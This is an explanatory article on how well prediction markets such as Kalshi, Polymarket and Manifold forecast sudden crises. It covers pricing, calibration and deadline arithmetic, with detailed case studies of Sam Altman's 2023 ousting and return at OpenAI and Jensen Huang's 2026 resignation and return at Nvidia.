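# How well prediction markets track sudden corporate and political crises

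## How event contracts work and how to judge them in a crisis

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The basic contract, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A $1 contract trades between zero and $1, and readers commonly take its price as a probability, so a price of 11 cents implies a probability of 11%. These probabilities now also reach people who don't trade. Dow Jones said in January 2026 that it would show them in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using them as leading indicators of security threats, according to *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026).

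Much of the markets' reputation is based on elections. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a comparison of 964 polls from five US presidential elections with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The market was closer than the poll to the result 74% of the time. But an election has a fixed date, a short list of possible winners and months of public polling, and a coup or the dismissal of a chief executive has none of these. A few people decide in private, the news breaks without warning, and the situation can reverse within days. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence that prices are reliable in a crisis.

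### From purchase to settlement

An event contract might read, "The chief executive of Company X leaves by 31 March." One trader thinks a departure is more than 11% likely and bids 11 cents for a Yes share. Another thinks it is less likely than that and bids 89 cents for a No share. The exchange holds the combined dollar and pays it to whichever trader turns out to be right. Traders set the price through their own buying and selling. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, contrasts this with sports gambling, where the gaming company controls the odds.

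Traders can sell a contract before the outcome is known. Roberts (2025), in *Investors are betting big on 'prediction markets' Kalshi and Polymarket*, gives the example of a contract on a heavily favored candidate that costs 80 cents and drops to 40 cents after a scandal. The owner can sell at a loss or hold on in the hope of a $1 payout. So some people trade on where they think the price will go next, without a firm view about the event itself.

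Settlement is the decision on which outcome occurred, and the payment that follows. It depends on the contract's written rule, and two venues can write different rules under the same headline. Roberts found that Kalshi's contract on Donald Trump leaving office would pay out only partially if he died, while Polymarket's had no such provision. A gap between two prices may therefore come from the wording alone. In a boardroom crisis, the wording can determine whether a chief executive counts as having "left" if the board fires him on Friday and takes him back on Wednesday.

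### Where the trading happens

Kalshi and Polymarket dominate real-money trading. Kalshi operates in dollars under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) states that a market offering event contracts to the general public as swaps or futures must register with the agency and follow its rules on what to list. Despite federal approval, several states contest Kalshi's sports contracts, and its co-founders face criminal charges in Utah, as Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States*.

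Polymarket runs two exchanges. The international one uses cryptocurrency and has operated offshore since 2022, when the company settled US charges that it ran an unregistered derivatives market. The other opened to Americans at the end of 2025, takes dollars and lists far fewer contracts, according to the Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). A public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can inspect, records every trade on the international exchange and the account addresses, but not the owners' names. Researchers can therefore reconstruct which account bought what and when, which makes Polymarket unusually useful for studying a crisis.

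Crisis contracts are a minor part of both companies' business. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the year to February 2026, sports made up roughly 87% of the $39.7 billion traded on Kalshi and 38% of the $36.2 billion traded on Polymarket. US law also lets the CFTC bar contracts involving war, terrorism or assassination from the exchanges it regulates, and in November 2026 the Senate passed a bill against bets on death, assassination and war.

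Two smaller sites, Manifold and Metaculus, work without real-money trading. Manifold users trade with play-money points, and anyone can write a question, so a contract on a breaking story can appear within minutes. Metaculus has no trading. Its users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a community forecast and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Someone with a valuable secret has little reason to use it on either site, because they would earn only points or reputation.

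### Why a price can stand for a probability

A trader who believes the chance of an event is q, and can buy at price p, expects to gain q − p on each share. She buys when the price is below her belief and sells when it is above. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived the price at which purchases equal sales. They assumed that each trader values money logarithmically, a standard way to model ordinary caution about large losses. A trader with wealth y then wants y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) shares, where a negative number means a sale. These demands add up to zero exactly when p is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

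In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski challenged the practice of reading prices as probabilities. He assumed that traders are indifferent to risk and stake all they have whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three Yes shares but only one and a half No shares. The market then clears only if No buyers outnumber Yes buyers two to one, so the price marks the 67th percentile of beliefs, which may be far from the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that this is the extreme case. They found that when traders are cautious and their beliefs span about ten percentage points, the price and the average belief typically differ by less than one point. The fit is best between 20 and 80 cents and worst near zero and a dollar. This is a problem for studying surprises, because the price is usually near zero the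 day before one.

An average of beliefs is also limited by what the traders know. Averaging works when many people each hold a little information and their errors cancel. If five directors have agreed on something and told nobody, the traders have no information about it to combine.

Trading fees can also keep prices slightly wrong. Kalshi charges a trader who accepts an existing offer 7% × p × (1 − p) per share, where p is the price in dollars, or at most 1.75 cents, according to River Markets, a commercial site. Polymarket's fee schedule from autumn 2026 has the same form, with a rate of 4% for politics and no fee for geopolitics. Kalshi's fee takes the largest fraction of the buyer's stake on long shots, although the fee per share is highest between 30 and 70 cents, the range highlighted in a guide to these fees (InGame, 2026). At 11 cents, the fee is about 0.7 cents, or 6% of the purchase.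 A price half a cent too low can stay there because the fee would exceed the gain from correcting it.

Thin trading is a bigger problem. A contract is liquid when people can trade a lot of it without moving the price much. The best bid on an obscure boardroom question might be 5 cents and the best offer 15 cents. The site may display the midpoint or yesterday's last trade, and a few hundred dollars could shift either one, so quoting "10%" suggests more precision than the market supports.

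Prices also depend on how long traders' money is tied up before settlement. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) write the price as the expected payout multiplied by a discount factor, which is smaller when settlement is further away. Their example is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded around 96 cents. Buyers would earn about 4.2% if it paid out, but they would have to wait most of a year, so they had little reason to push the price higher. Yes could therefore trade at about 4 cents even if almost nobody believed he would return that year.

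Maresca explains that the distortion is lopsided. If the fair price is 20 cents, a price two cents too low offers a buyer of Yes a return of 11%, while a price two cents too high offers a buyer of No only about 2.5%. Overpriced long shots therefore stay mispriced longer than underpriced ones, and long-dated prices drift towards 50%. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, for selected contracts. In Maresca's simulation, such interest removed about 83% of the accuracy lost over long horizons, but the traders were language models, and real traders may behave differently. The effect is negligible for a contract that expires in a week, because a week's forgone interest at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. It matters for the year-end contracts that often provide the only price from before a crisis.

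### Calibration and the Brier score

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of sports contracts, defines a market as calibrated if contracts trading at price p pay out with frequency p. For example, events priced at 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Calibration can change over a contract's life. In that study, prices behaved like probabilities midway through a contract's life but not in the final minutes.

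Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts. To score a single forecast, forecasters use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 11% scores (1 − 0.11)², or 0.79, if the event happens and 0.11², or 0.012, if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

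Even a perfectly calibrated market will regularly get a Brier score as poor as 0.79, which is the score when an event priced at 11% happens. About 11 of every 100 events at that price should happen, so a single one is very weak evidence that the market is miscalibrated. If three out of three unrelated events at 11% happened, the evidence would be much stronger, since the odds against that are about 750 to one when the prices are accurate.

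Markets are harder to judge from famous crises because those are all cases in which the event happened. If 100 companies each had a contract priced at 11% on the dismissal of its chief executive, and 11 chief executives were dismissed, a historian who studied only those 11 would find a Brier score of 0.79 every time and conclude that the market was useless. The average across all 100 companies would be 0.098. It is just as easy to overrate markets by counting how often they were on the right side of 50%. Fan and colleagues report that 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in No, so markets can be on the right side most of the time and still miss most of the events that matter.

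Calibration is not enough either. A market that gives every company 11% is well calibrated, but its prices reflect only the average rate of dismissals. Suppose a second market puts ten of the companies at 80%, and eight of them lose their chief executive. It puts the other ninety at about 3%, and three of them do. This market is equally well calibrated, but its average Brier score is 0.045, less than half the first market's. Its ten high prices are more useful to a reader worried about a crisis because they identify the companies most at risk.

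### The arithmetic of deadlines

Most contracts on a leader's fall are deadline contracts, which pay out if the leader falls by a stated date. To compare one with an event that happened in a particular week, analysts have to spread its price over time. They can do this with the hazard rate h, the chance per day that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Assume for the moment that h is constant. Cut a period of T days into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − hT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number raised to the power n. As the steps become shorter, this approaches exp(−hT). The chance that the event happens by day T is therefore

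P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT), which gives h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

Suppose a hypothetical contract on whether a leader will fall within 90 days trades at 20%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that rate is −ln(0.8)/90, or about 0.0025 a day, and the chance of a fall in the first week is 1 − exp(−7 × 0.0025), or about 1.7%. If the leader falls on day five, a critic could say that traders gave it a 20% chance or a chance of less than 2%. Both figures come from the same price, so a fair account has to say whether it means the chance over 90 days or over the first week.

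The formula also shows that the price should fall when nothing happens. After 60 quiet days, with the same hazard rate and 30 days left, the contract is worth about 7 cents. The price drops because there is less time left for the leader to lose office, even though nobody has become more confident in the leader.

The hazard rate is not constant in a crisis. A board meeting or an ultimatum can concentrate most of a quarter's risk in one afternoon. One resignation can set off others, and a failed attempt can make the next one less likely or bring it forward. Contracts with several deadlines on the same question show how the rate changes. Fan and colleagues give Polymarket's prices on 21 February 2026 for a US strike on Iran: 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents by 31 March and 75 cents by the end of the year. Applying the formula between those dates gives a hazard rate of roughly 3.2%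 a day for the first week, 2.5% a day in March and 0.14% a day for the rest of the year. A reader who had only the year-end price and assumed a constant rate would have estimated about a 3% chance of a strike in the first week, compared with the 20% implied by the market price.

The day before the strike on 28 February, the contract for that date had fallen to 7 cents. Traders had been broadly right that a strike was coming but wrong about the day, which a single price cannot show. The constant-rate figure is a useful baseline when no contract with a nearer deadline was trading, but it is a poor guide to what traders thought once trouble had become public.

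### Three questions for each crisis

The price before an event means the last price before the first public report, read alongside the deadline, the amount of trading and the contract's exact terms. Sometimes there is no such price. Of the 208 geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues dated, 76 had a main contract that opened less than a week beforehand. A market that opens after a crisis has started may still help people follow it, but gives no warning of the start.

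A market's speed should be measured from the first public report that meets the contract's rule, since settlement can come much later. A fast price move is a strength only if it is in the right direction. Roberts recounts that over the Labor Day weekend of 2025, rumors about Trump's health pushed Kalshi's implied probability that JD Vance would take office by the end of the year to 15%. The rumors were false, so a slower market would have been better.

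An early price movement may come from public reasoning or from secrets. An informed trade is one made by somebody who knows or understands more than the price reflects, whether from a careful reading of court filings or a phone call from a director. It becomes an insider trade when the trader uses confidential information that he or she had a duty not to use. Insider trades and trades based on public documents look alike on a chart, and both make the price more accurate. Outsiders can probably count on careful readers of public documents to be there next time, but a leak depends on somebody being willing to break a duty for money.

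Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the price, such as what newspapers had already printed and whether the buyers were established traders or new accounts making a single large bet hours before the news. Even then the inference is uncertain. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts made most of the profits from betting on dates, yet their trades predicted the timing of events no better than current prices did. A well-timed win is grounds for an inquiry, but some of the winners will have been lucky.

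## OpenAI, November 2023: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive without consulting investors. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with directors, and put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. On Sunday night it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. On Monday most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Shortly after 1 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 22 November, still Tuesday night in San Francisco, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, less than five days after his dismissal.

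### Before the dismissal

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Scott Alexander looked back at a Manifold market on Altman's position that had been running since September. On Manifold's own site, the price held steady until the day of the dismissal and then collapsed, so it gave no warning. The chart embedded in the article instead showed a gradual decline from October, which Alexander thought was a bug. Seen alone, that chart would suggest that traders had been losing confidence in Altman for weeks.

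The question was also poorly suited to detecting a short dismissal. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, probably the market in Alexander's chart, resolved on whether he would hold the job at the end of 2024, and a departure followed by a return counted as Yes. A trader who had foreseen the whole week would have had no reason to sell, except to buy back at a lower price after the announcement. The market traded at 93% once Altman was back. If it had stood at the same level in mid-November, the implied 7% risk over about 400 days would equal roughly a 1 in 800 chance for any given week, assuming a constant hazard rate.

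Very few people could have warned the markets. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* reports that Murati heard on Thursday night and that Microsoft got one minute's notice. The board acted at 3:28 p.m. Eastern on Friday, and *Fortune* had published Robison (2023), *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, on its website by 3:40. An insider would also have struggled to find a market where they could make money from the secret. Polymarket's contracts on the crisis appeared over the weekend, after the dismissal, and the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) dates Kalshi's to 20 November. The steady price on Manifold, where winners earn only points, is therefore poor evidence about whether a real-money market would have reflected a leak.

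### The weekend

By Saturday the dismissal was in doubt. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, lists the reports as they came in. The *New York Times* reported that Altman was pitching a new company to investors. *The Verge* reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and restore him, then wavered. *Forbes* described investors' plan to force his return by threatening lawsuits and the loss of computing resources.

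A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* quoted Manifold's probabilities at about this stage as 50% that Altman would return as chief executive and 38% that he would start another AI company. Those seem sensible, since newspapers were reporting that he might do either.

Conventional markets were less informative. Microsoft's shares fell about 1% after hours on Friday, did not trade over the weekend, and had recovered by Monday's opening. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency from another project that Altman founded, traded all weekend. *Worldcoin's price seesaws* (Weiss, 2023) records a fall from $2.04 to $1.84 after the dismissal, a rise to $2.54 on Sunday as the board considered reinstating him, and a drop to $2.29 by Monday morning, after Shear's appointment. The token moved in the expected direction each time, but nobody could convert its prices into a probability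 of Altman's return. At $2.29 it was worth more than before the dismissal, when Altman still had his job. Other AI-themed tokens had also risen that weekend, partly on news about Elon Musk's company xAI, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters*.

### From Shear's appointment to the agreement

Real-money prices exist for most stages of the story from Sunday night onward. Polymarket's main contract, "Sam back as CEO of OpenAI", paid out if Altman resumed the job by 31 December 2023. Its prices below come from CoinDesk, mostly from *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar*. The Kalshi prices come from Kalshi itself and from *Betting on Sam Altman*, a newsletter that Gutierrez and O'Malley sent out on the Tuesday.

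| Eastern time | News | Price of Altman's return |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, around midnight | The board appoints Shear | Polymarket falls to 10¢ |
| Monday morning | Microsoft says it will hire Altman (2:53 a.m.); director Ilya Sutskever says he regrets the dismissal (8:15 a.m.); staff publish their letter | Polymarket as low as 18¢ by midday |
| Monday afternoon | 90% of staff have signed | Polymarket 48¢ to 53¢ |
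| Monday evening | Bloomberg reports intensive negotiations | Polymarket 55¢, Kalshi about 60¢ |
| Tuesday | Bloomberg reports that Altman, directors and Shear have opened talks | Kalshi 59¢ in the morning, up to 88¢ in the afternoon, 76¢ before the announcement |
| Wednesday, after 1 a.m. | OpenAI announces the agreement | Polymarket about 97¢ by 3:30 a.m. |

On Sunday traders had leaned towards Altman's return, but they reversed when the news about Shear broke. They reacted quickly, but I would not give them much credit for it, because a 10% chance of his return looks too low even without hindsight.

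Bloomberg had reported at 11:16 p.m. that Murati wanted Altman back, investors were threatening to act, and the contract still had six weeks to run. Manifold's traders moved less. *Emmett Shear to be interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023), a post written while the news was breaking, described Manifold as "not totally convinced" and suggested that the main reason was the wording, since Shear's appointment was only interim and Manifold's question concerned a permanent one.

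The staff letter did more than any other news to raise the price again. Its signatories threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Zvi counts 505 signatories out of 770 employees at first and about 650 later. Read, in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, puts the share at 90% by the afternoon. CoinDesk does not give the exact time of the 18-cent low. Traders took hours to absorb the most important news of the crisis if the low came after the letter, but reacted within the morning if it came before. By the afternoon they had settled on roughly even odds, an estimate that readers could not get from the news reports alone. Bloomberg's story about negotiations then added only a few cents.

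A second Polymarket contract paid out if Shear was still chief executive at the end of Sunday 26 November. Late on Monday it traded at 68 cents, while the contract on Altman returning by the end of the year traded at 55. Both prices could be right, but only if Altman was fairly likely to return after 26 November. If Shear had a 68% chance of surviving the week, Altman had at most a 32% chance of replacing him by then, which left at least a 23% chance of a return between 27 November and the end of the year. The prices therefore implied a good chance of a drawn-out fight, but it ended little more than a day later. However, the Shear contract had traded as low as 32 cents earlier that day, and news of serious talks does not easily explain why it then doubled. So little money was in the contract that the swing may have been mostly noise.

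Kalshi later wrote that its traders had treated Altman's return as "a foregone conclusion" and had been bullish from the start. That account is generous, because the contract opened at 4:45 p.m. on Monday, after the staff revolt, and a price of 60 cents implies a 40% chance of some other outcome. The last price before the announcement, 76 cents, was a good forecast but still implied a 24% chance of another outcome.

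The fall from 88 cents to 76 also counts against the idea that a leak drove the price. Many people at OpenAI and Microsoft must have known something about the talks by Tuesday, and some may have traded even though Kalshi's rules barred anyone with material non-public information from doing so. But heavy buying by people who knew a deal was close should have pushed the price up.

### How thin the trading was

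According to Struct, a site that displays the blockchain record of Polymarket's trades, 225 traders made 1,710 trades worth $367,000 in Polymarket's contract on Altman's return, or about $215 a trade. Struct lists $93,000 in trading by 114 traders for *Emmett Shear still CEO of OpenAI by end of week*. Trading on Kalshi's market totaled $72,692. By comparison, OpenAI had been preparing a share sale that valued it at $86 billion.

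Even these totals overstate how much money went into forecasting. When the agreement became public, traders had bet just over $275,000 on Altman's return and $40,000 on Shear, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*. If CoinDesk and Struct count bets the same way, about a quarter of the first total and more than half of the second came afterwards, when people were buying a nearly certain outcome for a profit of a few cents a share or less. One account, Xinako, had paid about $30,000 for its Yes shares at an average of 65 cents, a large stake in a market of this size that may have moved the price by itself.

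On the smaller contracts, a single trade could produce an absurd price. Struct's *Sam Altman back on OpenAI board by Nov 30* lists a purchase of 75 Yes shares at 23 cents in the middle of a run of trades at a tenth of a cent. That $17.30 purchase briefly raised the probability implied by the last traded price from about 0.1% to 23%. Play-money prices were also easy to move. On Manifold's market about Altman's tenure, which had 633 traders, one user raised the displayed probability from 11% to 12% with 20 points.

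On Monday evening, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi were surprisingly close, about five cents apart, even though their questions differed slightly. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) required OpenAI to announce Altman as its next permanent chief executive by the end of 2024. That gave him an extra year to return, but he could have been ruled out if OpenAI had appointed another permanent chief executive first. The difference in wording and the thin trading could easily explain a five-cent gap.

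Manifold is harder to compare because few of its prices from that week have a time attached. Its 50% price from the weekend came before Shear's appointment, while Polymarket's similar price on Monday afternoon came after the staff revolt. Metaculus forecasters also correctly favored Altman's return, ending at 99% on *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?*, but that final figure does not show how early they reached it.

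### Betting on the reason

Traders also bet on why the board had acted, but these markets were much less useful. The largest, on Manifold, drew 1.7 million points of play money. Its creator let anyone add an answer, so users entered near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", which split the probability. Alexander found that the leading answers, apart from "we won't know", eventually all gave much the same account: the board thought that Altman was manipulating its members to get rid of Helen Toner, one of the directors. But because that account was spread over several answers, no single price showed how likely traders thought it was.

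The creator had promised to count every true answer as true. This rule favors vague answers, because they are the safest to hold. Someone entered the board's own phrase about candor, and the creator disqualified it. Alexander preferred a rival market with a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers, whose creator could apparently divide the payout, giving perhaps 90% to a boardroom dispute and 10% to a worry about AI. But a fixed list can go out of date, and if the true explanation is one that nobody listed, all the plausible answers end up under "Other".

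Neither design solves the main problem, which is that anyone can check whether a chief executive has gone, but only the four directors knew their reasons, and those may have differed. Whoever settles the market has to choose one account, so traders do best by predicting that person's decision. Manifold's *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* made this explicit. Its creator would poll people they considered trustworthy and follow the majority. The price of 20%, from 526 traders, was a forecast of that panel's opinion, which is of some use to a reader who knows and respects the panel.

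Polymarket set a stricter rule for at least one contract, on a personal allegation about Altman. It required "definitive evidence" by 30 November that the allegation was part of the reason for the dismissal, and Struct records $60,000 in trades by 34 traders. Under such a rule, the price reflects the chance that proof will emerge in time as well as the chance that the explanation is true. Suppose traders are 80% sure of an explanation for a dismissal, but see only a one-in-ten chance that definitive proof will emerge within two weeks if it is true. A Yes share is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 cents, and a casual reader would conclude that the explanation is probably false. When the allegation concerns someone's private life, such a price is useless as evidence, and the contract gives the allegation more publicity.

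Two weeks was far too short for the evidence to emerge. On 21 November the *New York Times* reported on a clash between Altman and Toner. Zvi's *OpenAI: The Board Expands* recounts that a later *Times* article named Murati and Sutskever as major sources of the board's concerns, which Murati strongly denied. Two years after the dismissal, Zvi's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025) discussed newly public testimony from Sutskever, including a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". A market that stays open long enough to reflect such evidence tends to lose its traders. Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?*, which runs until 2028, has attracted 18 traders.

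### Waiting for settlement

Polymarket's return contract did not pay out when OpenAI announced the agreement. CoinDesk reported that morning that nobody had yet posted a resolution to UMA, the outside service that Polymarket used to decide outcomes. There was some reason to wait, because the rule required Altman to resume his role and OpenAI had announced only an agreement in principle. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates the formal reinstatement to 29 November. The contract's deadline was the end of December, so the delay cost holders little. Yes rose from about 97 cents to 99.9 in the last trades that Struct lists, so anyone who sold early gave up three cents at most.

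The Shear contract paid Yes if he remained in "the official position of CEO" through 26 November, which fell between the announcement of Altman's return and his formal reinstatement. A trader reading the terms literally could have argued that Shear still held the office that day, and one account did pay 5 cents for Yes late in trading. Almost everyone else expected the announcement to count, and No sold for 99.5 cents or more in the final trades.

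Kalshi had avoided this ambiguity by specifying that an announcement was enough, and it closed trading at 10:13 on Wednesday morning. Yet it lists the payout date as 31 December 2024, more than 13 months later, without giving a reason. If winners waited that long, they lost about 4 cents on the dollar in interest, assuming a rate of 4% a year.

In 2025, traders brought up the OpenAI case while disputing whether Andy Byron, a chief executive whose company had placed him on leave, had lost his job. Polymarket Guide's *The Fundamental Disagreement* recounts that one participant objected to the comparison because OpenAI's board had formally removed Altman before installing an interim chief executive, whereas nobody had officially confirmed that Byron was out.

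## Nvidia, November 2026: the resignation and return of Jensen Huang

Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for AI, lost and regained its chief executive within eleven days in November 2026, much as OpenAI had within five days three years earlier. Kalshi's market on who would run Nvidia next drew $52.5 million (Shalev 2026, *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang's Return*), about 700 times the total for its market on OpenAI. Traders nevertheless missed both the resignation and the return, which suggests that thin trading was not the main weakness in 2023.

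On Sunday 8 November the board announced an inquiry into Jensen Huang's relationship with a business executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that the directors supported him at first. On Wednesday the *New York Times* reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who answered directly to him. Huang resigned on Thursday 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over while the board looked for a permanent successor. On Monday 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him.

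### The resignation

On the afternoon of 9 November, Polymarket's traders gave a 16% chance that Nvidia would announce Huang's departure by the end of the year and a 22% chance that it would do so by the end of March 2027, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026). On 10 November, two days before Huang left, the year-end price was down to 13.5%, according to *黃仁勳去留成賭盤！預測市場吸金近60萬美元 75%都押「1結果」*, from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網.

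The price was 16% with 52 days left in the year. If the hazard rate was constant, it was −ln(0.84)/52, or about 0.0034 a day, and the chance of a departure within three days was 1 − exp(−3 × 0.0034), or about 1%.

That figure almost certainly understates what traders believed. The risk of a departure in a scandal is greatest in the first days, when reporters are still investigating and directors have not decided what to do. Polymarket's two deadlines show that traders expected the risk to fall over time, because the implied daily rate for the rest of 2026 was about four times the rate for the first three months of 2027. The risk was probably uneven within the remaining 52 days of 2026 too. If traders placed half of it in the first week, they gave him nearly a 4% chance of leaving within three days.

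Kalshi's prices for later dates are less plausible. Its traders put the chance of a departure at 33% before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029. These prices imply that Huang had a 28% chance of leaving in the second half of 2027 if he was still there in July, but only a 4% chance of leaving in all of 2028 if he was still there that January. There is no obvious reason for the chance to fall so sharply. Trading across all the dates totaled only $266,000, and anyone correcting the discrepancy might have had to tie up money for more than two years.

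The 16% price may still have been a fair estimate when traders made it. The directors were publicly backing Huang, and the report that preceded his resignation had not yet appeared. A shrewder trader might have allowed more for further revelations, since many business reporters were now looking for them, but nobody outside a newsroom could have known that one would appear two days later.

A price from Wednesday night would show how fast traders reacted to the second report, but Thursday's coverage gives only the contract's trading volume. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* that volume rose from about $305,000 on Monday to more than $22.5 million by Thursday lunchtime. Some of that trading probably came after the resignation, which was public by 9:55 a.m. on Thursday.

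Traders were quicker to see that Congress would want to question Huang. On 9 November they gave him a 46% chance of testifying by January, on a Kalshi contract with only $2,500 in trading. By the 12th the price was about 91%, and on the day he was reinstated his testimony was a week away (Verbalaitis 2026, *'Suspicious' Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO's Return*). Traders had much more information about the testimony than about the dismissal, because committees demand testimony in public while directors discuss dismissals in private.

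### The return

When Huang resigned, Kalshi's traders gave Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's high-performance computing division, a 37% chance of succeeding him, the highest of any candidate. They gave Kress 19% and Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, 9%. Polymarket's prices were similar.

That afternoon Polymarket opened a separate contract on when Huang might rejoin the company. On 14 November it showed a 5.8% chance that he would return by the end of the month, 10.8% by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. Two days later, after reports that he was already discussing a comeback, *Nvidia stock teeters again* (Pringle, 2026) put the odds at 40% "by next year". This was probably a later price for a return by the end of 2027.

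Huang's chance was lower in the succession contracts. On the evening of Sunday 22 November, Polymarket's traders gave Buck about a 13% chance and Huang about 11% (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11%*). Kress and Tim Cook, the former chief executive of Apple, had lower odds. Traders had lost confidence in Buck but hadn't settled on anyone else. These four together had at most about 46%, so more than half the probability was spread over other outcomes.

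The gap between 40% and 11% may be largely due to the contracts' different terms. Huang could rejoin Nvidia after someone else had run it for a year, but the succession contract would resolve in his favor only if he was the next chief executive. Readers would have thought a comeback quite likely if they saw only the 40% price and dismissed it if they saw only the 11% price.

By early Monday, Huang's odds had risen to about 19% on Polymarket. At 5 a.m., a Kalshi contract on the type of successor had an outside hire at 57% and an internal one at 33%, with Huang's return at about 16% before the news. These add up to 106%, which can happen when displayed prices are slightly out of date or mix bids and offers. After Nvidia confirmed the reinstatement, Huang's odds jumped within minutes to 97% on Polymarket and nearly 100% on Kalshi. Traders reacted quickly, but the company's announcement was already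 public.

Traders had some public clues. Employees, former employees and shareholders had signed an open letter asking for Huang's reinstatement, and on Sunday night Donald Trump called for it on Truth Social. Traders had not expected that either, giving such a call a 20% chance of happening before December and a 38% chance before January. Even after the post, Huang's price on Polymarket was only about 19%. Although presidents do not usually choose chief executives, that looks low given how much Nvidia depends on the government's permission to sell advanced chips abroad.

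The contract on a return by 30 November was slower still to respond. Soon after 2 a.m. on Monday, hours after Trump's post, traders could buy it for 3 cents. Nine days earlier, when it traded at 5.8%, the implied hazard rate was about 0.0037 a day. At 3%, with just under eight days left, the rate was about 0.0039. The price had roughly halved because about half the remaining time had passed, and traders had hardly changed their estimate of the daily chance despite the comeback talks and the president's intervention. Very low prices are only a rough guide, however, because the gap between buying and selling prices can be large relative to the price. On 14 November, a buyer of Yes paid 6.8 cents and a seller received about 4.7.

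Taken at face value, the prices implied a less than 2% chance (roughly 16% times 11%) that Huang would both leave and return by the end of the year. That estimate is embarrassing, but one famous surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration.

### Why the volumes differ

Reports of how much people traded on the crisis range from under $100,000 to more than $50 million, mostly because they cover different contracts and dates.

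| Contract | Volume reported |
|---|---|
| Polymarket: date of Huang's departure | $305,000 on 9 November; $22.5 million on 12 November |
| Kalshi: date of Huang's departure | $266,000 on 9 November |
| Kalshi: next chief executive | $1.5 million on 12 November; $52.5 million on 23 November |
| Polymarket: next chief executive | $630,000 on 12 November; over $11 million on 23 November |
| Polymarket: date of Huang's return | $454,000 on 14 November |
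| Kalshi: whether Trump calls for reinstatement | $330,000 on 23 November |
| Kalshi: internal or external successor | nearly $100,000 on 23 November |

On the day of Huang's return, *Fortune* reported a total of more than $11 million across three contracts, but these did not include Kalshi's main succession market, which had $52.5 million.

That largest figure is also a poor measure of how much money backed the forecast of Huang's return, because it covers every candidate over nearly two weeks and Shalev recorded it after the announcement. From Friday's close until just before the news on Monday, buyers put $517,036 into the Huang contract, about 1% of the total. Volume can also mean money paid or face value. Buying 300,000 Yes shares at 13 cents, for example, costs $39,000, but the shares have a face value of $300,000.

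### Nvidia's stock price

Investors in Nvidia's stock reacted to the same events with far more money. Even on Kalshi, traders put $111 million in 24 hours into contracts that track the stock price, while the succession contracts had drawn $1.5 million in total by 12 November. The table compares event contracts with the stock. Its figure for the fall in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, comes from White (2026), in *Issue 112*.

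| Day | News | Event contracts | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 November | First trading day after the inquiry is announced | Departure by year-end 16% | Down nearly 10% |
| Thursday 12 November | Huang resigns | Buck favored to succeed him, at 37% | Down about 5% in the morning, to about $165 |
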